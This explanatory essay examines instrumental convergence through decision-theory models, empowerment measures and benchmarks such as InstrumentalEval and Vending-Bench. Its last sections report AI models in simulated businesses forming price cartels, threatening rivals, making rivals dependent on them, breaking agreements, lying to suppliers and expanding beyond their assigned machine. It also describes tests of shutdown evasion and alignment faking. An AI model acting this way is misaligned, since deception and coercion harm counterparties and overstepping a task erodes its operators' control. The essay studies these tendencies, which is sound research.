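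One commenter asked Turner about long training in rich environments, where a system learns to pursue specific outcomes across many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, saying "You train for agency, you might well get agency", but it still wasn't obvious to him that it would lead to disaster by default.

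## An agent whose desires are drawn at random

Thorstad objected that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. But an observer who doesn't know those values still needs some expectation about what the agent will do. Gallow and Tarsney both put a probability distribution over what an agent might want and work out what it would be likely to do. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He accepts that an agent trained for some task may be likelier to want that task than anything else, but sets this aside to see what follows without it.

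### A single choice

Gallow describes an agent's desires by giving a number to each "world", meaning a complete way things might turn out. He makes three assumptions about these numbers. Every world has the same expected value. A world's value is as likely to be a given distance above that average as the same distance below it. And an observer who learns how much the agent likes some worlds learns nothing about how much it likes the others.

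On these assumptions, an agent that chooses once between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. Inverting any set of desires, so that a world 0.2 above the average is now 0.2 below it, reverses every preference between acts. The inverted desires are exactly as likely as the original ones, so for each draw in which the agent would rather seize a power station than water a plant, there is another in which it would rather water the plant.

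With three or more acts, the odds can be uneven. Suppose one act guarantees a single outcome, and each of two others leads to its own coin toss between two further outcomes. If the values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the agent chooses the guaranteed outcome 37 percent of the time and each coin toss 32 percent of the time. A coin toss is worth the average of two random values, and averages tend to fall nearer the middle, so the guaranteed outcome is the most likely of the three to be the best and also the most likely to be the worst. Gallow proves that, with normally distributed values, the agent becomes more likely to choose an act as that act leaves less to chance. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to, adding up the squares and taking the square root, so a guaranteed outcome scores 1 and a coin toss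 scores about 0.71.

This is one of three biases he finds, and he doubts it has much to do with Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself cleverer can't easily foresee what it will choose afterwards, so the bias may even count against cognitive enhancement. A bias also doesn't make any particular act likely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

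### Take or Wait

Most of the goals on Bostrom's list are supposed to be useful later, so Gallow also looks at series of choices. In a game he calls Take or Wait, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are five prizes, and the agent knows from the start how much it likes each one. It takes the first prize only if that is its favourite. If the values are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of this is 1/5, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

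Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. On one view, the agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if it would later do better by dropping the plan. Philosophers call such an agent resolute. In Take or Wait, a resolute agent has five plans, one for each prize. Each plan is equally likely to be the best, and four of them begin with waiting.

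On the more orthodox view, the agent is "sophisticated", meaning it reasons backward from what it would choose later. On the first day, it compares the first prize with the prize it would take if it waited. Its desires won't have changed, so it would take the best of the other four prizes, which beats the first prize with probability 4/5. This agent reaches the same answer by considering how good its later choice will be, without counting plans.

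The two kinds of agent can behave very differently when an agent can't trust its later self to follow the plan. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only paperclips. Yesterday a perfect predictor gave it 100 paperclips if, and only if, it predicted that the agent would hand one over today. Before deciding whether to hand one over, the agent can give up 90 to avoid learning the prediction. Suppose it always chooses the act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. A resolute agent learns the prediction, hands over one paperclip as planned and ends up with 99. A sophisticated agent knows that it would refuse once it had learned the prediction, in which case the predictor would have given it nothing. So it gives up 90 to avoid learning the prediction, hands over one more and ends up with 9. Take or Wait contains no predictor, so the two kinds of agent behave the same way there.

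Waiting was free in that game. Suppose the prizes have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every prize after the first is worth c less because the agent had to wait. If the first prize is worth x, the agent waits when the best of the other four is worth more than x + c, which has probability 1 − (x + c)⁴. Averaging over x gives

chance of waiting = ∫₀^(1−c) [1 − (x + c)⁴] dx = 4/5 − c + c⁵/5.

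| Cost of waiting | Chance that the agent waits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 7% |

A penalty of 0.3 for waiting removes the bias. Adding prizes makes waiting more likely only up to a point, because no prize is worth more than 1. However many there are, the chance of waiting stays below 1 − c, where c is the penalty, so an agent facing a penalty of 0.6 will probably take the first prize even if a million others follow. If values had no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, enough extra prizes would outweigh any fixed penalty.

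The agent in these calculations knows the value of every prize before it moves, so when it waits, it is going after a particular prize rather than keeping its options open. Only the observer is uncertain. Suppose instead that the agent must decide whether to wait before it learns what any of the prizes is worth to it. The first prize is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the other four 0.8, so the agent waits if the penalty for waiting is below 0.3 and takes the first prize if it is above 0.3. At a penalty of 0.2, every such agent waits to keep its options open, while 40 percent of agents that already know their favourite take the first prize.

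### More choices, but perhaps a shorter life

In Take or Wait, the agent that waits risks only a prize. Gallow gives another example in which the route to more choices may kill the agent. At each turn, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game and leaves it alive, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, and all the others start with Russian roulette. So a resolute agent that is equally likely to choose any plan will probably play.

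If the game allows at most two rounds, two of the three plans start by playing. With normally distributed values, the agent plays 64 percent of the time, slightly less than two thirds because the outcome of playing depends more on chance. Gallow adds that a sophisticated agent would take the safe option more often than a resolute one. This is true if, as he stipulates, the resolute agent is equally likely to choose any plan. But if both agents choose by expected utility and their desires stay the same, they make the same choices in this game.

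Gallow's model doesn't assume that an agent must be alive to get what it wants. The result seems odd because most people do assume this. In the model, dying is one more outcome with a random value, and the agent may prefer it to being safe. Gallow posted a draft of the paper as *Instrumental Convergence?* in 2023 and explained in the discussion below it that an agent can have desires about worlds in which it dies early or never exists, so its goal can come about without it. Someone who thinks that an agent's goals usually need its continued work will see survival as more useful, but that is a claim about which goals are likely, and a model that treats all desires uniformly doesn't include it.

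His third bias does match an entry on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent can either change its desires in a way that will make it choose a, or keep them and then choose between a and b. Changing them leads to a with new desires, while keeping them leads to whichever of a and b it prefers, with its old desires. The agent therefore compares one random value with the better of two, and keeps its desires with probability 2/3 if all three values come from the same distribution.

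There are exceptions. An agent might want only to press the left button as often as possible. If pressing left makes it want only to press the right button, and pressing right changes its desire back, then it can't press left even once without changing its desires. Letting them change is therefore the best way to get what it now wants.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. The paper may be right that rationality doesn't forbid giving up a goal. But Gallow's agent compares possible futures using the desires it has when it chooses, and judged by those desires, it usually has something to lose by changing them.

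### What the agent is allowed to care about

All these probabilities depend on what counts as a separate outcome. Suppose an agent presses a button three times, choosing left or right each time. If it presses left first, a screen goes dark permanently. If it presses right first, the screen stays on and each later press turns it red or green. The agent gives an independent random value to each outcome it can distinguish from the others.

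| What the agent cares about | Outcomes after left | Outcomes after right | Chance that it keeps the screen on | The same with ten presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture | 1 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| The whole series of pictures | 1 | 4 | 80% | 99.8% |
| The pictures and its own presses | 4 | 4 | 50% | 50% |

An agent that cares about the series of pictures almost always keeps the screen on when it has ten presses, because this leaves 512 possible series against one. The bias disappears if the agent also cares which buttons it presses, because it can press the dead buttons in as many ways as the working ones and may happen to like one of those patterns best. Turner and Tadepalli's example from *Montezuma's Revenge* depended on a similar distinction between valuing actions and valuing outcomes.

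Gallow calls a decision "small world" if the same world could follow from two different acts, and "grand world" if each world's description also determines which act the agent chose. He prefers grand worlds for thinking about real agents because a small-world model could rule out some preferences in advance. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of π may not want to stop to rearrange anyone's atoms. He notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and Turner and colleagues, start from small worlds.

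Grand worlds don't always remove the bias toward more choices. Take or Wait already records what the agent did, and the agent still waits four times in five. Taking a prize ends the game, so it leaves fewer possible futures no matter how finely we describe them. In the screen game, by contrast, the agent has the same number of presses left either way.

Tarsney raises the related problem that an agent might simply dislike seeking power. If there is no limit to how strong that dislike can be, nobody can be certain that the agent will choose power, whatever the reward. He suggests that power could still be the more likely choice, since an observer who knows nothing about the agent has as much reason to expect it to like power as to dislike it. Take or Wait supports this. Suppose the agent is equally likely to like or dislike waiting, with a strength of 0.3 either way. It waits 97 percent of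 the time if it likes waiting and 50 percent if it dislikes it, for an average of 73 percent. As these feelings get stronger, the average falls toward one half but never below it.

### Do similar worlds have similar values?

The sharpest objection to Gallow's argument came from a commenter on the draft. Gallow's theorem compares one act with another, and for a resolute agent a whole plan counts as an act. But Bostrom's thesis is about early steps that many plans share. In Take or Wait, the plan of taking the first prize is as likely to beat the plan of waiting for the third as to lose to it, yet the agent waits four times in five. So an agent can be equally likely to favor either of any two plans and still be very likely to start in a particular way. In the same way, nearly all the best plans could begin with acquiring better technology.

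The commenter proposed testing this in a model with a million time steps, where the agent edits a list of a thousand numbers that describe the world. It can spend its first step on technology that makes every later edit ten times as large. Gallow replied to an early version of the proposal that two biases would work against each other. If gaining power leads to more choices, more plans begin that way, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He had no idea which effect would be stronger. The commenter then specified that the edits were perfectly predictable and that technology didn't change the number of actions available, so that neither bias would apply.

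Whether technology still helps depends on Gallow's third assumption. Suppose the agent can reach any of three neighbouring points without the technology, and any of three points far apart with it. If all six points have independent values, each set is equally likely to contain the best one, so the technology has no advantage. If neighbouring points are worth the same, the first set has only one value and the second has three, so the agent chooses the technology with probability 3/4.

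Other commenters thought independence unrealistic for this reason, and they seem right. Few imaginable goals would give two worlds that differ by one grain of sand values as far apart as those of two worlds picked at random. But assigning similar values to similar worlds can also weaken the case that agents will seek power. Thorstad's Dreamland contains many ways of counting sheep, but they are so alike that it might attract an agent no more than a single shutdown state.

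One commenter went further and argued that every distribution over goals is arbitrary except the one that actual training produces. Gallow had defended his distribution as the most natural reading he could find of the claim that an intelligent agent could want anything, and asked critics which they would use instead.

### Four ways to rank situations by power

Tarsney tries to assume less. His agent maximizes expected utility in a finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes. The observer treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the utilities of any two leaves the observer's probabilities unchanged. The observer also doesn't rule out any range of utilities, and assumes only that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. The utilities needn't be independent, and high utilities needn't be as likely as low ones.

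Dropping that last symmetry matters even for a choice between two acts. Suppose an agent can holiday by the sea, in the mountains or in a city. One act gives the sea for certain, and the other a coin toss between the mountains and the city. On Gallow's assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either act. But an agent that dislikes one destination and is equally happy with the other two takes the certain holiday two times in three, because the coin toss is better only if the sea is the place it dislikes. An agent that wants only one destination takes the coin toss two times in three.

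Tarsney compares two situations, A and B, in four ways based on the lotteries they offer, and asks which one a random agent would choose.

| Ranking | A ranks above B when | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery in B, and others | It is more likely to choose A |
| Interiority | For every lottery in B, A also offers all the lotteries close to it | It almost certainly chooses A |
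| Permuted inclusion | A offers a relabelled copy of B, and other lotteries | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| Permuted interiority | A offers a relabelled copy of B, and all the lotteries close to that copy | It is more likely to choose A |

The larger-set argument applies again when A includes every option in B. If B offers only the sea and A offers the sea or the mountains, an agent that prefers the mountains chooses A, and one that prefers the sea is indifferent between A and B.

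To illustrate interiority, suppose B gives each of three destinations a one in three chance, while A lets the agent raise any one of them to one half, leaving the other two at a quarter each. Any agent that prefers some destinations to others does better with A. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may work roughly like this, though he admits that this idealizes a good deal.

An agent would also accept some risk to get from B to A. If the three destinations are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to it, B is worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.625. It would try for A even if it had just under a 20 percent chance of ending up at its least favourite destination instead. Gallow had argued that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney replies that the proofs are elementary, but they show that some agents will give something up for power. He also points out that Gallow's complaint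 was about power to achieve the agent's own ends, while his own rankings don't depend on what those ends are.

The relabelled rankings cover more cases but predict less. Suppose B is a single lottery, with a chance of 1/2 for the sea, 1/3 for the mountains and 1/6 for the city. A offers two lotteries. One gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in the same order, and the other gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first is B with the sea and the mountains swapped, so A contains a copy of B plus an extra lottery. The extra lottery only shifts more of the chance from the sea to the mountains, which appeals to agents that would have chosen A anyway. The agent chooses A if it prefers the mountains to the sea and B if it prefers the sea, and each is equally likely.

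If A also offers every lottery close to the copy, some agents that would slightly prefer B to the copy now find something better in A. A randomly drawn agent is then more likely to choose A than B, though not always certain to. For example, B might give a 60 percent chance of the sea and 20 percent each for the mountains and the city. A might offer the mountains for certain, the city for certain, a coin toss between the sea and the mountains, or any mixture of these. A is the more likely choice, but an agent that wants only the sea still chooses B.

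### Why no ranking covers every case

Many pairs of situations don't fit any of the four rankings. Tarsney proves that no single measure of power that covers them all can predict what random agents do.

His proof uses two situations. In Remove, the agent rules out one destination and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. In Boost, it raises the probability of one destination to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the other two.

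| | Remove | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent content with either of two destinations | 1 | 4/5 |
| Agent that wants only one destination | 1/2 | 3/5 |

If someone ranks Remove above Boost, Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents want only one outcome, and those agents choose Boost. If someone ranks Boost higher, Tarsney can pick a distribution in which nearly all agents are content with two outcomes, and those agents choose Remove. Ranking the two equally also fails, because agents would have to be equally likely to choose either under both distributions. The conditions don't let the observer rule out any kind of agent entirely, but they allow either kind to be as rare as one likes.

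One natural measure of how much an agent can do takes each set of outcomes, finds the highest probability with which the agent can bring about something in that set, and averages these probabilities over all the sets. With three destinations there are eight sets, including the empty one and the full one. Remove scores 0.69 and Boost 0.65. The measure gives the wrong prediction for agents that want only one thing, though it seems reasonable. Like this measure, POWER, the measure from the maze, always gives a number, but that number depends on which rewards one averages over.

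An observer who knows a little more can get a definite answer. If the agent's best destination is worth 1, its worst 0 and the middle one m, then Remove is worth (1 + m)/2 and Boost is worth 3/5 + m/5, so the agent prefers Remove when m is above 1/3. If the three values are independent and spread evenly over the same range, m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses Remove two times in three. This prediction depends on the assumption about how the values are distributed, and Tarsney's notion of complete ignorance doesn't supply that assumption.

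### Near-absolute power

Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with this power can choose any lottery that any other situation offers, so it doesn't face the trade-off between Remove and Boost. It can guarantee a favourite outcome whether it has one or several. No agent would prefer another situation, although an agent content with two destinations gains nothing by moving from Remove to absolute power.

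Real agents can't be certain of anything, but near-certainty is almost as good. Suppose an agent can pick any destination and have a 98 percent chance of reaching it, with a 1 percent chance of ending up at each of the others. On the scale above, this option is worth at least 0.98 to every agent. It is better than Remove unless the middle destination is worth about 0.98 or more, so if values are evenly spread, about 98 percent of agents would choose it.

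This assumes that the agent can have the power if it wants it. Tarsney says that the most interesting calculation would be for an agent that may fail and would be much worse off if it did, but he leaves it to others. The three destinations allow a simple version of it. Suppose an attempt at absolute power succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the agent with its worst outcome. If it doesn't try, it either has no influence, with a one in three chance of each destination, or already has Remove. It should try if q is above (1 + m)/3 in the first case and above (1 + m)/2 in the second.

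| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Share that tries, if it otherwise has no influence | Share that tries, if it otherwise has Remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 0% |
| 2/3 | 100% | 33% |
| 3/4 | 100% | 50% |
| 9/10 | 100% | 80% |

An agent that can already avoid its worst outcome needs much better odds before it will seek power. Tarsney argues more generally that if future AI systems have a good chance of near-absolute power, most would find it tempting unless their other prospects were already very good or the drawbacks very serious. If they live among many rivals, as people do now, and seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

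### How far the two papers disagree

Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is mostly false but contains some truth, while Tarsney concludes that the small part that is true matters. They accept the same decision theory, and neither found a mistake in the other's proofs. Both find that an agent with randomly drawn desires tends, other things being equal, to move toward situations with more choices.

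Tarsney and Gallow differ mainly in which situations they compare. On survival, Tarsney compares a living agent with the same agent dead. Gallow asks whether the agent will choose the safe option over the alternative, which might be a round of Russian roulette followed by another choice. None of Tarsney's rankings applies to these two options, because the safe one has a certain outcome and every plan that begins with playing is a gamble. So his theorems neither contradict Gallow's example nor help predict what the agent will do in it.

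Gallow and Tarsney both think that much more argument is needed to establish a danger to humanity. Gallow doubts that getting rid of people would give an agent more choices, because people's actions constantly force new decisions on it. Trying to get rid of them might also leave a lot to chance, since success would depend on how they responded. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random draws, or that designers will find it hard to give them better ones. But he says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry, so a modest bias could matter a great deal if the rest of the argument held.

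Thorstad later extends Gallow's conclusion. He thinks an argument for dangerous power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about how a system is built, how well it can learn values and what environment it trains in. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, cite Gallow and say that the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation. They are sympathetic to the idea that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare such a system to nation-states, which may seek power without obliterating every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people in other countries.

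## Artificial agents rewarded for open futures or given other goals

Gallow and Tarsney calculated what agents with random desires would do, while other researchers have built agents and watched how they behave. Some of these agents aim only to keep their options open. Others have an ordinary goal, such as running a small business, and may or may not gather resources and control while pursuing it.

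### Counting the places an agent can reach

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, which they called empowerment. It is the most information that the agent's next few actions can carry about the state it ends up in:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′).

Here A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the state afterwards, and p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about S′. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, describes the world as a channel through which the agent sends signals to its own sensors. An agent that can reach any of eight places could send one of eight messages by choosing where to go, which is 3 bits.

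Mutual information equals the uncertainty about S′ minus the uncertainty that remains once A is known. If every action has a fixed result, the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all N reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ N.

Suppose an agent is in one cell of a five-by-five grid. At each step it can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay put.

| Steps ahead | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment in a corner | Cells reachable from the centre | Empowerment in the centre |
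|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 4 | 15 | 3.91 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |

An agent that looks two steps ahead and always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment goes from the corner to the centre in four moves. One that looks eight steps ahead has no reason to leave the corner, because it can reach the whole grid from anywhere.

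Empowerment measures only the agent's control over its future. If every action sent the agent to a random cell, it would have 25 possible futures but an empowerment of zero.

### An agent that never spends its options

Once the two-step agent reaches the centre, it stays there because every move would lower its score, even though it could go to any of 13 cells. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that the measure counts what an agent can change but doesn't have to. The agent doesn't follow the action probabilities that give the maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same distinction for people, for whom the maximization is used only to score their situation, not to predict what they will do in it.

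The traveller bought the flexible ticket because they were eventually going to travel. An empowerment maximizer would buy the ticket and keep renewing it, but it would get no option value in the economists' sense because it has no preference among destinations.

Adding a goal can change where the agent settles. Suppose it also gets a reward for each step it spends in one corner. By staying there, it gives up 3.70 − 2.58 = 1.12 bits of empowerment per step, so it will settle in the corner only if the reward is worth more to it than 1.12 bits. With a smaller reward, it stays in the centre and never gets the reward. The agent's designer has to decide how much reward is equivalent to one bit, because the definition of empowerment doesn't specify this.

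### The pole that swings itself up

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a related idea in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They imagined a force that pushes a physical system toward states with more varied futures. It is

F = T ∇S,

where S is the entropy of the paths the system might follow over a fixed time, ∇S points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the push. In their simulations, a particle in a box moved to the middle. A cart with a hanging pole attached swung the pole up and kept it upright, although nobody had told it that upright was better.

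A hanging pole swings back after a small push, so its possible futures are much alike. An upright pole can fall either way, and small movements of the cart decide which, so balancing it keeps both possibilities available. An engineer would normally have to specify the upright position as the target, so it is impressive that the system found it without one. Balancing a pole happens to be a task that people already wanted done, but someone who wanted the pole to hang at rest would have to work against the force.

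Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that they had found a potentially general model of adaptive behaviour, and connected it with intelligence. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the model's assumption as maximum ignorance, meaning that the observer treats every path open to the agent as equally likely and uses this to work out which choice the agent will probably make now. The neighbour who bet on the street with nine shops reasoned in much the same way, but the neighbour's ignorance had no effect on where the woman went. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's model, the number of possible paths produces a force that moves the system, but someone who already knows where they are going isn't moved by how many paths are open.

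Kappen (2013) argues in *Comment* that the force is zero if time passes in discrete steps and the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere. The entropy of a path is then the sum of the uncertainty added at each step, which is the same wherever the system starts, so S has no slope. A force can appear when the disturbances depend on the system's state. For continuous time, Kappen argues that the result depends on a function that the original paper doesn't specify. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, calls the general claim about adaptive behaviour "only partially true".

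These objections count against a general principle, though they don't invalidate the simulations. The outcome depends on how the modeller sets up the noise and, as on the grid, how far ahead the agent is set to look.

### Assistants that leave decisions to the user

A designer can also have an agent maximize someone else's empowerment. This avoids the problem of unused options, because the other person will use them to pursue their own goals. Ellis, Myers and colleagues did this in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) with programs that suggest code while a person types. Coding assistants often write a long block that starts well but then solves the wrong problem, and the user has to repair it.

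The Empower method starts from finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation of the original text is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, then stop. The assistant learns to fill in predictable code and leave the next real decision to the user. The language model receives only the code so far, not the problem the program was meant to solve, so a decision doesn't count as predictable just because the problem statement implies it.

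Empower is linked to empowerment because the information that a user's next word carries about the final program can't exceed the uncertainty about that word. A predictable word therefore gives the user little influence, and the user loses little if the assistant writes it. But an unpredictable word may not give the user much influence either. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. So Empower saves the user from typing text that doesn't matter, but it doesn't measure how many programs the user could still write.

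Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on 4,138 programming-contest questions, each with one solution attempted by another language model. They tested the assistants on 554 newer questions, with a language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 percent higher with assistants trained using Empower than with assistants trained on fixed-length continuations.

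Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each. One was trained with Empower. The other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions.

| | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
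| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly liked it, but the 78 percent was only 14 of 18 people, and they may just have liked fewer and shorter interruptions. The two tests also used different thresholds. A continuation had to be at least 80 percent likely in the simulation but only about 6 percent likely in the human study, which is a loose standard for "obvious". Ellis and colleagues chose the lower threshold after people in a pilot study preferred it.

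Assistants trained on users' approval may drift the other way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Users gave higher ratings to exchanges with greater potential to do so. A measure of the user's options could help correct this drift if it were accurate.

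Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to maximize its own empowerment would be a general power-seeker. Power would be its final goal, so explaining its behaviour would not require instrumental convergence.

### Stories with a score

The early evidence on agents with other goals comes from text games. In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues built a test called MACHIAVELLI from 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories containing about half a million scenes. They used the language model GPT-4 to label which choices gained the player power, harmed other characters or involved deception. An agent trained to collect as many of the games' achievements as possible tended to seek more power and do more harm than one that chose at random. The researchers could reduce the harm, for example by telling language models to act morally, but this usually lowered the score somewhat.

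The story writers decided what earned the trained agent an achievement, and in a story about court intrigue, that may be winning the throne. A higher score then comes with more power by design, even though nobody told the agent to seek power, so the result is weak evidence about goals in general.

### What language models write about shutdown and copying

InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues published in 2025, tests language models on 76 written tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deceiving people. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and an answer counts as instrumental at 0.5 or above. Of the six categories, only running copies of oneself comes close to gathering resources. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that researchers often measure power-seeking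 this way, as a tendency to elude human control.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the test to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model first learns from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. If a model learns from reward that power is useful, the rate should rise in the last stage.

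| Stage of training | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| Better and worse answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate of instrumental answers rose, then fell to less than half its starting level. Compared with the first-stage model, the final model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on 3 others. The rate for a larger version of the model, tested only at the first and final stages, fell from 35.5 percent to 22.4 percent.

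The evidence for the decline is stronger than the evidence for the peak. Two judging models agreed on 88 percent of the final model's answers but only 55 percent of those at step 200, little better than a coin toss. But the decline may have occurred because the researchers cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens (roughly 800 words). Reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length, so the cutoff may have removed more of the later versions' conclusions.

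Even taken at face value, the result doesn't contradict Bostrom. Copying itself to another computer doesn't help a model solve an equation, so its training never rewarded this. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such training narrows a model's behaviour around whatever the answer-checker rewards.

Many of the prompts encourage the behaviour, and Alparslan and colleagues classed 41 of the 76 as framed in harmful terms. They found that framing explained only about 15 percent of the variation in scores, and that the decline was unchanged after they removed framing's detectable effect. This result helps to explain the change over training, but not how often the model would give such answers to a neutral question.

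In at least one model, a short instruction at the end of the prompt affected instrumental behaviour far more than whether power would have served the goal. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) added a short text to the end of each task given to Qwen3-30B Instruct, keeping the goals the same. The model showed instrumental behaviour 81.69 percent of the time when the text encouraged it and 2.82 percent of the time when the text discouraged it.

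### A year of running a vending machine

In the tests above, the models mostly describe what they would do. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) instead had models run a simulated business, using tools to email suppliers, search for products and set prices. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500, one vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year. The model pays $2 a day for the machine, and the run ends early if the model misses more than ten daily payments in a row. Suppliers may try to cheat the model, and customers demand refunds.

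The best models now do this well. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. But the prompt makes the bank balance at the end of the year the only measure of success. Money is the model's final goal, so a growing balance is no evidence that agents with other goals would gather money. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five newer simulations of shops and sellers, and says that such tests mainly score the business on its accumulated results. They therefore have the same limitation.

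How models treat their competitors is more informative, because the goal in the prompt doesn't mention controlling anybody. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, and each has its own score. Anthropic's Claude models have behaved quite differently from one release to the next.

| Model, with date of report in 2026 | Treatment of competitors |
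|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Formed a price cartel, sent rivals to expensive suppliers, and sold to desperate rivals at a high markup |
| Opus 4.8, May | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier models |
| Fable 5, June | Started price collusion and planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies |
| Opus 5, July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| Opus 5.5, September | Considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time |

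The first row comes from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Sending a rival to an expensive supplier raises the rival's costs, which is a small-scale version of what Salop and Scheffman described. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6 and two later models used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, but Opus 4.8 did not.

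Fable 5 comes closest to seeking power as a step toward something else. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's reasoning about a chance to profit while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The model was seeking control over another agent to make money, though this was one instance. In Andon Labs' other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

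Opus 5 went further in some ways. Inc. Russia reports that the model offered rivals wholesale discounts only if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to install a second machine, although its task was to manage one.

The cartels were unstable. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 and, once the others had agreed, cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it cut its price to $2.14 too. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management about Opus 5 and demanded a penalty. The agents were free to break their promises, so the promises didn't bind them, a problem Schelling would have recognized. Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

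The prompt encouraged competition but didn't suggest these methods. In tests of the model Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, an entry in a guide to Anthropic's report on the model. That threat gives an agent an obvious reason to outperform the others, so its ruthlessness is weaker evidence of what a profit goal alone leads to.

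Opus 5.5 had the same sort of goal and the same opportunities as Opus 5, but it turned down collusion thirty times. Its opponents were different, so the comparison isn't perfect, but that difference is very unlikely to explain so many refusals. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still lied to suppliers. Once, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. It had apparently come to rule out collusion but not lying, though both could be profitable.

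A high score doesn't require misconduct either. GPT-6 Astra made the most money of any model in the solo test, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5 when each ran alone, but that difference is within the margin of error Andon Labs gives for Opus 5. The solo test also has no rivals to collude with, so it doesn't measure what refusing to join cartels cost.

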